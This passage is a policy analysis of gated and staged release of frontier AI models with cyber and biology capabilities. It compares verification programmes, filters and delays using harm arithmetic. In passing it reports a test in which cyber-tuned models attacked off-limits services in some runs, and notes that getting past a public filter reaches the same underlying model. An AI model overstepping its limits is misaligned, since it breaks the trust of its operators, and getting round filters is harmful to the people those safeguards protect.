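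A few months can still help with measures that don't need factories. Companies that make DNA to order could improve how they check orders, and public health agencies could start using the new model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the first users include government partners and vetted developers working on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, and that OpenAI is paying for their access. Early access mostly lets them start long projects sooner.

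The developer can also use a delay to improve its own filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release of Fable 5 by weeks or months, so the company released the model with almost all biology requests blocked. That delay would have been long enough to improve the filter but too short to develop new vaccines.

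### The harm one user could do

Most computer break-ins damage one organisation and its customers, and the victim can often restore its systems from backups. Some attacks spread much further, and an attack on a hospital can kill. But a contagious disease released by an attacker could keep spreading long after the attacker stopped, including in countries the attacker never meant to harm.

The expected damage from malicious users is their number multiplied by each user's chance of success and by the damage each success would cause. The table compares biology and cybersecurity using invented figures.

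| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Biology with strong physical barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a malicious user succeeds | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Damage from a success | $10 million | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected damage per malicious user | $1 million | $100 million | $1 million |

A developer willing to accept $50 million of expected damage could tolerate 50 malicious users of its cyber tools, the number who got past the check in the earlier example of 100,000 applicants. It couldn't tolerate even one malicious user of its biology model if that user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If the chance were 1 in a million, a malicious user would be equally dangerous in either field. The case for a stricter check in biology therefore depends on whether the greater damage from a successful attack more than offsets the lower chance of success.

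Developers also learn less from experience when disasters are rare. If each malicious user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a developer could admit 1,000 of them and still have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, so a clean record would be very weak evidence for opening access further. Cyberattacks are more frequent and usually smaller, so developers can learn more from them. Staged release therefore loses another of its advantages in biology, because early stages provide less evidence about the danger of later ones.

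### Institutions that already review the work

Biology has a better starting point than cybersecurity for checking users, because many universities and companies have biosafety committees that review laboratory work with hazardous material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy from the main US funder of medical research, would strengthen these committees and extend biosafety rules to all biohazards. The existing rules are nearly 50 years old and centre on engineered genetic material.

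A separate US policy, released in July, bans federal funding for experiments that could make biological agents dangerously more harmful. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions receiving federal life-science funding must assess all their life-science research for these risks, name a responsible official and train researchers every year. Institutions that break the rules can lose funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

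In biology, an AI developer could ask an applicant which committee approved the project, then confirm the approval with the institution. This would be good evidence of the applicant's role and of an authorised task, two of the five facts a developer might want to know. Cybersecurity has no approval process as uniform, and often no institution is responsible for what a researcher does next.

However, these institutions were designed to oversee laboratories, and much of a model's use comes before any laboratory work. Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the July policy mostly leaves out purely computational research. A scientist who wants a model only for analysis may therefore have no approval to show. Careful laboratories in other countries will also have different paperwork, so a developer that relied on American certificates would repeat the unfairness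 of the early cyber programmes.

Credentials in biology are no better at proving intent than credentials in cybersecurity. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, although he died before any trial. Governments can also give their weapons scientists genuine affiliations. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes.

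### How many people need the restricted ability

Few people need a model's help with work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, so a developer could take the time to check each one, perhaps by visiting their laboratory. In cybersecurity, by contrast, almost every organisation has software to defend, and OpenAI already has thousands of professionals in its programme.

But this comparison works only if the restriction is narrow. Anthropic treats virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual use, and molecular design is routine in the pharmaceutical industry. Legitimate work can also look alarming. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

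Refusing these researchers can hold back useful work. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% typical in the field. Anthropic chose the test and published the result, though two outside organisations did the laboratory work. A developer that restricts all molecular design has to vet much of the drug industry and loses the advantage of having few applicants.

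### The life-science access programmes

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters but all other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 1 September 2026, when only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the programme at that point as an invite-only beta. By late November, researchers could apply, and the programme also covered Mythos 5.2.

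Anthropic also applies its default 30-day retention to biology, and its temporary exception for customers with zero data retention mentions only members of the cyber programme. Thirty days is short for biology because a laboratory project can take many months.

OpenAI has several routes, which differ in the model they offer and how they relax its safeguards.

| Programme | Who can join | What it unlocks | Main conditions |
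|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology filters | Other safeguards remain; 30-day records by default for Mythos |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations | Specialised life-science models | Public benefit, good governance, approved users only |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Mainline models for approved biology work | A purpose that fits the institution's mission, controls on insiders |
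| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Biosafety and security checks; weapons-related answers still blocked |

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for legitimate researchers. Institutions apply to the program through their OpenAI account representative.

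OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the fullest conditions. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for their organisation. The organisation must review who has access, name someone to watch for insider threats, and have a way to report misconduct. It must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the organisation's credentials in breach of the terms.

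These conditions make the institution partly responsible for enforcement, which suits a field where institutions already supervise research. The approved uses are broad, including vaccine development, supervised teaching and due diligence on life-science businesses, so OpenAI relies heavily on the institution to notice when someone with a legitimate job uses their access for something else.

A developer can widen access without ending vetting, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI launched it for US enterprises in April, then ended the research preview in September and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. Keeping the vetting makes sense if it has to last until defences improve, because the world's readiness for an outbreak would have changed little in five months.

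People outside these programmes still use models that know a lot about biology, so those models' filters matter too. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked 94.2% of hazardous prompts in a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. About one prompt in 17 therefore got through, though the figure doesn't measure how useful the answers would have been to an attacker.

### What is known about the danger

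Anthropic judged in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's next threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was more capable but had not crossed that threshold either. Its tests of the newer model included an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts.

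Some of the June tests measured how far the model could replace scarce expertise. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that general biologists working with Mythos matched the scores of specialists. They took 16 hours to do an analysis that Anthropic estimated would otherwise have taken 72.5 working days. These results concern analysis by trained scientists and don't show that the model could make a beginner competent in a laboratory.

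A trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Of the 153 participants, some had help from AI models and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four people and five people. The models didn't produce a large improvement, but so few people succeeded that the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate.

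The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't establish what current ones can do. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* finds that scores on biology benchmarks, including tests of laboratory troubleshooting, have risen clearly across generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their safeguards block the riskier tasks. Higher scores make the 2025 result less reassuring, but answering a laboratory question well is still much easier than carrying out a successful experiment.

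There is little direct evidence of misuse. In September Anthropic said it had found examples in which people could have used its systems toward developing biological weapons, but some outsiders were sceptical, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* in Business Standard.

### Skill, materials and DNA orders

People who think the danger is overstated point out that a biological attack requires practical skill, equipment and materials as well as instructions, whereas a working exploit can do damage as soon as someone runs it. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that laboratory work remains the "final test" in biology. The invented example uses a low chance of success because of these barriers. If they are strong enough, a few wrongly admitted users may be no more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity.

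This is a good argument about novices, and Hong and colleagues' trial supports it. It is much weaker for the well-resourced attackers in Anthropic's June judgement, who may already have a laboratory and trained staff and could lack only the specialist advice that a model provides. The trial and the judgement are compatible because they concern different people.

The physical barriers may also weaken. Anthropic is working on having Claude direct robots in its own laboratory with limited human intervention. Kauderer-Abrams said the technology was in its "very early innings", so it does not yet remove the need for skill. If it improves, laboratories that let customers run experiments remotely will need to check those customers too.

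DNA-synthesis screening stops some attackers regardless of which AI model they used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who is buying. Screening works well only if nearly all suppliers take part. It also depends on the same kind of institutional credentials as an AI access programme, so an insider at a respected laboratory may pass both checks.

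### Tools and data outside the gate

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for a biology gate than for a cyber gate. If a comparable open model arrives after four months, cyber defenders will have fixed many of their software's flaws, but biology defenders will have barely started. The lag in biology may be longer or shorter, but it would have to be many years for vaccines and detection systems to catch up. A biology gate may therefore need to last indefinitely, even though its developer can't keep it effective for that long.

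General-purpose models are also only part of what needs controlling. Researchers have built many specialised tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 AI models in biology. Most are probably harmless. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed a framework for *managed access* to biological AI tools, which makes access depend on the user and the risk instead of publishing every tool openly. But an academic group that publishes a tool may have no staff to vet its users, so a shared service that vetted users for many groups would be more practical than having each group do it separately.

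Another option is to restrict the data used to train models. An international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter rules for sensitive biological data in AI training sets, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Under a tiered system, most data could stay public, while researchers would need approval for the small part that would teach a model something dangerous. This could also limit open-weight models, because it takes effect before anyone trains them. But somebody would have to decide which data are dangerous, and vaccine researchers may need the same data. Nobody can recall data already on the internet, so the tiers would mainly protect results not yet published.

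## How the two controls are combined

Developers in 2026 usually applied more than one control to a model. They changed who had access, when access began and what users could do with the model, often announcing two of these changes together. The release histories of Anthropic and OpenAI show how the combination of controls shifted between February and November.

### Anthropic, April to November

| Date in 2026 | Step | What changed | What prompted it |
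|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview for about 50 Project Glasswing partners | Who: a first circle of defenders | The model's skill at exploiting flaws, and a lack of safeguards fit for public release |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Who: a second circle | Experience with the first partners, and a forecast that rivals would catch up within a year |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for vetted users | What: the public gets the model without its most dangerous abilities | New filters |
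| 21 August | Claude Security scans run on Mythos 5 | What: customers get findings and patches, but not the model | A judgement that finished outputs carry less risk |
| 1 September | Version 5.1 | The model, while Mythos stays with a small vetted group | A stronger model |
| 6 October | Three verification tiers | Who and what: teams can apply, and get filters that suit their work | Tests of the new filters |
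| 9 November | Version 5.2 | The model, and how much the public filters block | A stronger model and more precise filters |

Project Glasswing began with eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Wider access would depend on whether Anthropic could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The next stage of the release was tied to those safeguards and not to the defenders' repairs, so Anthropic could widen access while many of the flaws its partners had found were still unfixed.

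On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough to offer such cyber abilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had been looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it made the release possible by giving up much of the precision. Filters sent many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, including some harmless ones, to an older model. The public got Fable's other abilities, and only vetted users had access to the dangerous ones.

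Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. It had added 150 organisations in eight weeks, and at that rate reaching 100,000 would have taken about a century. That is probably why its later steps relied less on choosing partners. In August it began selling the results of Mythos scans to companies outside Glasswing, and in October it let any security team apply to the merged programme.

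The public's wait also shrank. People outside Glasswing waited nine weeks after Mythos Preview for a public model in its class, and a government order took that model offline three days later. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together, so everyone outside the company got the model's general abilities at the same time, but access to its cyber and biology abilities was still restricted.

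### OpenAI, February to November

| Date in 2026 | Step | What changed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber pilot | Who: verified users face fewer blocks | Filters that slowed honest work, and rival models on the way |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber and extra tiers | Who and what: a more permissive model for the top tier | Preparation for stronger models within months |
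| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber in limited preview | The model | A new general model two weeks earlier |
| 10 August | Blue and Red tiers, GPT-5.6-Cyber | What: each tier gets different models | Complaints about refusals, and the expected spread of AI attacks |
| September | GPT-6 Astra in phases | When and what: a limited group first, then the public without advanced cyber help | The first Critical rating |
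| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers | When: some approved customers before others | A second Critical model, trained for security work |

OpenAI initially gave access to more people than Anthropic did, but later limited its highest level of access to fewer users. In the February pilot, anyone could use GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's filters in place, verified users had fewer requests blocked, and security teams could ask to join an invite-only group for more permissive models. OpenAI expected to change the scheme as it learned from early participants, so the pilot was partly a staged release from the start.

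In April OpenAI said that its current safeguards were good enough for broad release of its general models, but that models trained to be permissive needed tighter control. GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of these permissive models, could search a compiled program for flaws without the source code. OpenAI gave it to vetted security firms and researchers, and let US and British government institutes test its abilities and safeguards. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI cyber researcher, told Axios that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The next model followed within about three weeks, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

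OpenAI also restricted part of a general model, Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that not every user gets all of the model's cyber abilities, and that the broadly released version handles defensive tasks. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This reverses identity gating, since everyone starts with ordinary access and loses some of it if there is evidence against them. Honest users don't have to prove their identity, but the developer has to notice something suspicious before it can restrict a user, and a banned user can open a new account.

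By November, OpenAI was staging access among customers it had already verified. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that GPT-6 Cyber went to a small group of approved Red customers, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that GPT-5.6-Cyber began opening to every Red customer on the same day. A company could therefore pass the stricter check and still have to wait for the newest model, which is hard to reconcile with Matin's remark.

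OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to fewer customers than GPT-5.6-Cyber, although the newer model behaved better in testing. OpenAI's test gave each model a difficult task in an environment with services that were easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked these services in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and GPT-5.6-Cyber only High, so it was probably more worried about what a malicious user could do with the model than about the model overstepping its limits on its own.

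Google combines the two controls in a similar way. In September, it gave vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model first, and its Fairwind Program offers them a version without cyber guardrails.

### Widening circles

All three companies start with a small group of vetted users and add more. The identity check determines who can be in each group, and the schedule determines which group gets which model. A new model goes to the smallest group first, while the previous one is extended to larger groups.

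Each step, though, shortens the head start for defenders in the outer circles. GPT-5.6-Cyber took 87 days to go from announcement to general access within Red. If attackers get a comparable open-weight model after about four months, the last group of Red customers has roughly one month to use GPT-5.6-Cyber before then. Those customers could work with GPT-5.6 Sol while they waited, but a developer that wants defenders to make repairs should move between circles in weeks.

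Because user verification keeps criminals out of the first release stage, a month without incidents is good evidence for admitting more security teams but weak evidence for opening the model to everyone.

### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model, but Mythos lacks some of Fable's restrictions, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes. In Fable 5.2, a filter checks each request. Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests instead, and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. Customers who build their own software on the model have to set up this handover themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

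Combining the two controls lets a developer release most of a model's capabilities immediately. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. Most scientists would hardly notice a difference of 0.7 percentage points, but virologists and penetration testers would notice a much larger one because the safeguards are strictest in their fields.

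With paired versions, the public release is only as safe as the filter and the model behind it. Anyone who gets past Fable's filter reaches the same underlying model that vetted users have, although that model may still refuse some requests. The fallback, Opus 4.8, is weaker than Fable, which limits the damage, but it isn't harmless. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, it sometimes produced a working proof of concept or exploit before a filter stopped it, so Axios's June statement that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests is too strong as a general claim.

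OpenAI's pairs work differently, because its cyber models have extra training as well as looser filters. A Blue user of GPT-5.6 Sol faces no system-level cyber filter, yet the model still refuses nearly all the advanced requests in OpenAI's refusal test. An attacker who defeats the outer filter therefore gains less than if the two versions differed only in their filters. But OpenAI has to train and test a second model for each generation, whereas Anthropic can move a customer between levels mostly by changing settings.

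### Patches without the model

Some users need the results of a dangerous capability but don't need to direct it themselves. A hospital, for example, needs to know which of its programs have security vulnerabilities and how to fix them, but it doesn't need to ask a model for an exploit.

Claude Security, which Anthropic connected to Mythos 5 in August, works on this principle. The customer selects its own code, and the model scans it in the background. The customer then receives a list of findings, each with the type of flaw, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. Customers cannot type instructions to the model, so they cannot ask it to write an exploit. Programmers who want help applying a fix use whichever models they already have. Anthropic is also working with security companies to run Mythos inside their products under the same limits.

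This kind of access replaces much of the identity check with a limit on output. Help Net Security reports that business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program. A company with no security specialists can then benefit from a model it could not control safely or usefully.

The scanner's output still carries some risk. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that customers own, but open-source code is easy to copy, so a dishonest customer could put someone else's project in its own repository, scan it, and get a list of flaws ranked by severity. The customer would still have to write the exploits, perhaps with an open-weight model, but would know where to start. An honest maintainer needs the same list, so Anthropic can't remove the information without removing the benefit. Anthropic could check who controls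 a project before scanning it, which is easier than judging the intentions of everyone who asks.

Researchers who look for unusual attacks lose the most under this arrangement. They have to pursue hunches and ask follow-up questions that no product designer anticipated, so a fixed scanner can't replace access to the model. A developer that offers finished outputs widely can reserve its reviewers' time for these researchers.

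### What better filters leave for the gate

In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security. The drop was about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If the filters covered only those two subjects, about three quarters of the requests blocked under 5.1 would have concerned cybersecurity, but they also cover a few others.

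A fall in blocks is an improvement only if the filter now passes harmless requests that it used to stop. A developer could also halve its blocks by letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the figures come from its own products, and the number of blocks alone can't confirm this. Outsiders would need to know how often each version stopped dangerous requests and how often it stopped harmless ones. Fable 5.2 also still blocks whole categories of work, including penetration testing and exploit writing, so the improvement has probably come from requests that are close to those categories but not clearly in them.

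Suppose the improvement is real, and 60% of the legitimate users who would have applied for cyber access no longer need to. In the earlier example, 99,500 legitimate and 500 malicious users applied, and the check wrongly refused 5% of the legitimate users and wrongly admitted 10% of the malicious ones. Now only 39,800 legitimate users apply, along with the same 500 malicious ones.

The check then wrongly refuses 1,990 people instead of 4,975. It still admits 50 malicious users, because a better filter gives attackers no reason to stop applying. Those 50 make up about one in 760 of the people admitted, up from one in 1,900, so the admitted group is smaller but less trustworthy on average. But the developer has only 40,300 applications to review instead of 100,000, so the same staff can spend about two and a half times as long on each.

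No filter can distinguish a maintainer from an attacker when both send identical requests. With better filters, user verification is needed only in these cases, where evidence about the user is most useful.

### Three schedules for one year

This comparison of a delay, a lasting gate and a temporary gate uses the same example of 100,000 people and assumes that everyone wants access on the first day. One *user-day* is one day of access for one user. A 90-day delay denies 99,500 legitimate users a total of 8,955,000 user-days, then gives 500 malicious users access for the remaining 275 days of the year. A gate refuses 4,975 legitimate users and admits 50 malicious ones for as long as it lasts.

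| Schedule | Legitimate user-days lost | Malicious user-days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day delay for everyone, then open release | 8,955,000 | 137,500 |
| Gate for the whole year | 1,815,875 | 18,250 |
| 90-day gate, then open release | 447,750 | 142,000 |

By this count, the delay is worse for honest users than the year-long gate and better for attackers. Compared with the temporary gate, it prevents only 4,500 malicious user-days and takes about 8.5 million more user-days from honest users.

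The choice between keeping the gate and opening the model after 90 days is closer. Opening it gives honest users 1,368,125 more user-days and attackers 123,750 more, or about 11 honest user-days for each malicious one. If a malicious user-day does more than about 11 times as much harm as an honest one does good, the developer should keep the gate.

However, user-days are a poor measure of harm. An attacker may need only an afternoon to get a working exploit, while a defender may need months of access. A day of access also counts the same for a hobbyist as for a maintainer of the Linux kernel. Attackers who pass a check are likely to be more skilled than those who fail, so each day of their access is likely to be more harmful. An open release also reaches people who would never have risked applying for access, so 137,500 is probably too low a figure for the user-days that follow it.

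The harm from a malicious user-day also depends on when it happens, because it does less damage once defenders have fixed the flaws the attacker would have used. During a delay for everyone, outside defenders don't have the model, so most of the flaws it could have found for them are still there on day 91. A gate lets them start finding and fixing flaws with the model before general release. If they spend one month searching and then fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, half are gone by day 90. The 137,500 later user-days are then about half as dangerous, which reduces the temporary gate's total from 142,000 to the equivalent of 73,250 full-strength user-days, far below the delay's 137,500.

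Filters on the public version have a similar effect. If they stop 90% of malicious use after day 90, the 137,500 days fall to the equivalent of 13,750. Adding the 4,500 from the gated period gives 18,250, the same total as for the year-long gate, because the identity check also stops 90% of malicious users. Honest users are better off with the filtered release as long as it wrongly blocks less than 5% of their work, since the identity check refuses 5% of honest people.

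Paired versions use the filter and the gate together. Suppose the developer offers a filtered model to everyone from the first day and an unfiltered one to verified users, and the filter blocks 5% of honest work and 90% of malicious work. An honest user loses work only if the check refuses them and the filter blocks their work. Honest users would then lose about 91,000 user-days over the year, one twentieth of what they would lose under the year-long gate.

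Attackers also benefit from having two routes, because they need to get through only one. The 50 who pass the check account for 18,250 user-days. The other 450 use the public version, where a tenth of their attempts succeed, adding the equivalent of 16,425 user-days. The total of 34,675 is nearly double what the check would allow if there were no public version. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the extra days can do.

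If a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model on day 120, the 450 people whom the year-long gate refused can use that instead, and the gate stops hardly anyone from then on. Over the whole year, it therefore prevents only 13,500 more malicious user-days than the 90-day gate, all of them between day 90 and day 120.

### The facts that should decide

The first choice is whether to give some defenders early access or make everyone wait. Early access lets a few malicious users in, but it also lets defenders reduce the danger before the wider release. If *p* is the share of malicious applicants who pass the check, *G* the number of days before open release, and *T* the length of the whole period, early access reduces total harm when repairs remove more than this share of the danger:

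p × G ÷ (T − G)

With a 10% pass rate and a 90-day gate, over a full year, repairs have to remove 0.1 × 90 ÷ 275, or about 3.3%. Defenders with a good flaw-finding model should easily manage that. Even if the attackers who pass are five times as harmful as the average attacker, repairs have to remove only about 16%.

The choice between the schedules depends on how accurate the checks are and how quickly weaknesses are repaired. The damage each attacker can do isn't in the formula, because it raises the harm under both schedules by the same proportion. In biology, if halving the weaknesses takes five years, as in the earlier invented example, 90 days with one month of searching removes about 2.3% of the danger. That is less than 3.3%, so a 90-day gate before an open release would do slightly more harm than a 90-day delay. Both would be bad policies for a capability that could help cause a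 pandemic, because both end in open release with the defences nearly unchanged.

Harm per user becomes important when the developer decides whether to open the model to everyone. In the example, opening it gives access to 11 wrongly refused honest people for each malicious one. If half the flaws are fixed and filters stop 90% of malicious use, each day of malicious use is a twentieth as harmful. The developer can then open the model if a day of malicious use, without the fixes and filters, would do at most about 220 times as much harm as a day of honest use does good. This calculation ignores the honest requests that the filters block. A tool that finds common website flaws may well meet this condition, but one that helps a trained team build a pathogen would miss it by a very wide margin.

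An access restriction is useful only while the developer's lead lasts. A developer whose lead will last four months gains little from planning a twelve-month restriction, and should put its effort into admitting defenders in the first few weeks. Since nobody knows in advance how long the lead will last, it makes more sense to end the restriction when a comparable open model is released than on a fixed date.

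Delaying access for everyone still makes sense when user verification is almost useless, or when the developer needs a short time to finish something that outsiders can't help with. If malicious applicants pass verification as often as honest ones, early access is just an early release to fewer people. Another good reason to wait is that a much better filter will be ready soon, as long as the developer can say what it is waiting for. Anthropic decided not to wait for a better biology filter for Fable 5, and biologists bore most of the burden.

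These facts differ between capabilities within the same model, so a single release date will usually be wrong for some of them. A developer might release ordinary coding help to everyone on the first day, sell finished security scans to businesses in the same week, and restrict exploit writing to verified testers until open models can do it as well. It would keep detailed help with dangerous pathogens for a few inspected laboratories, with no planned end date.
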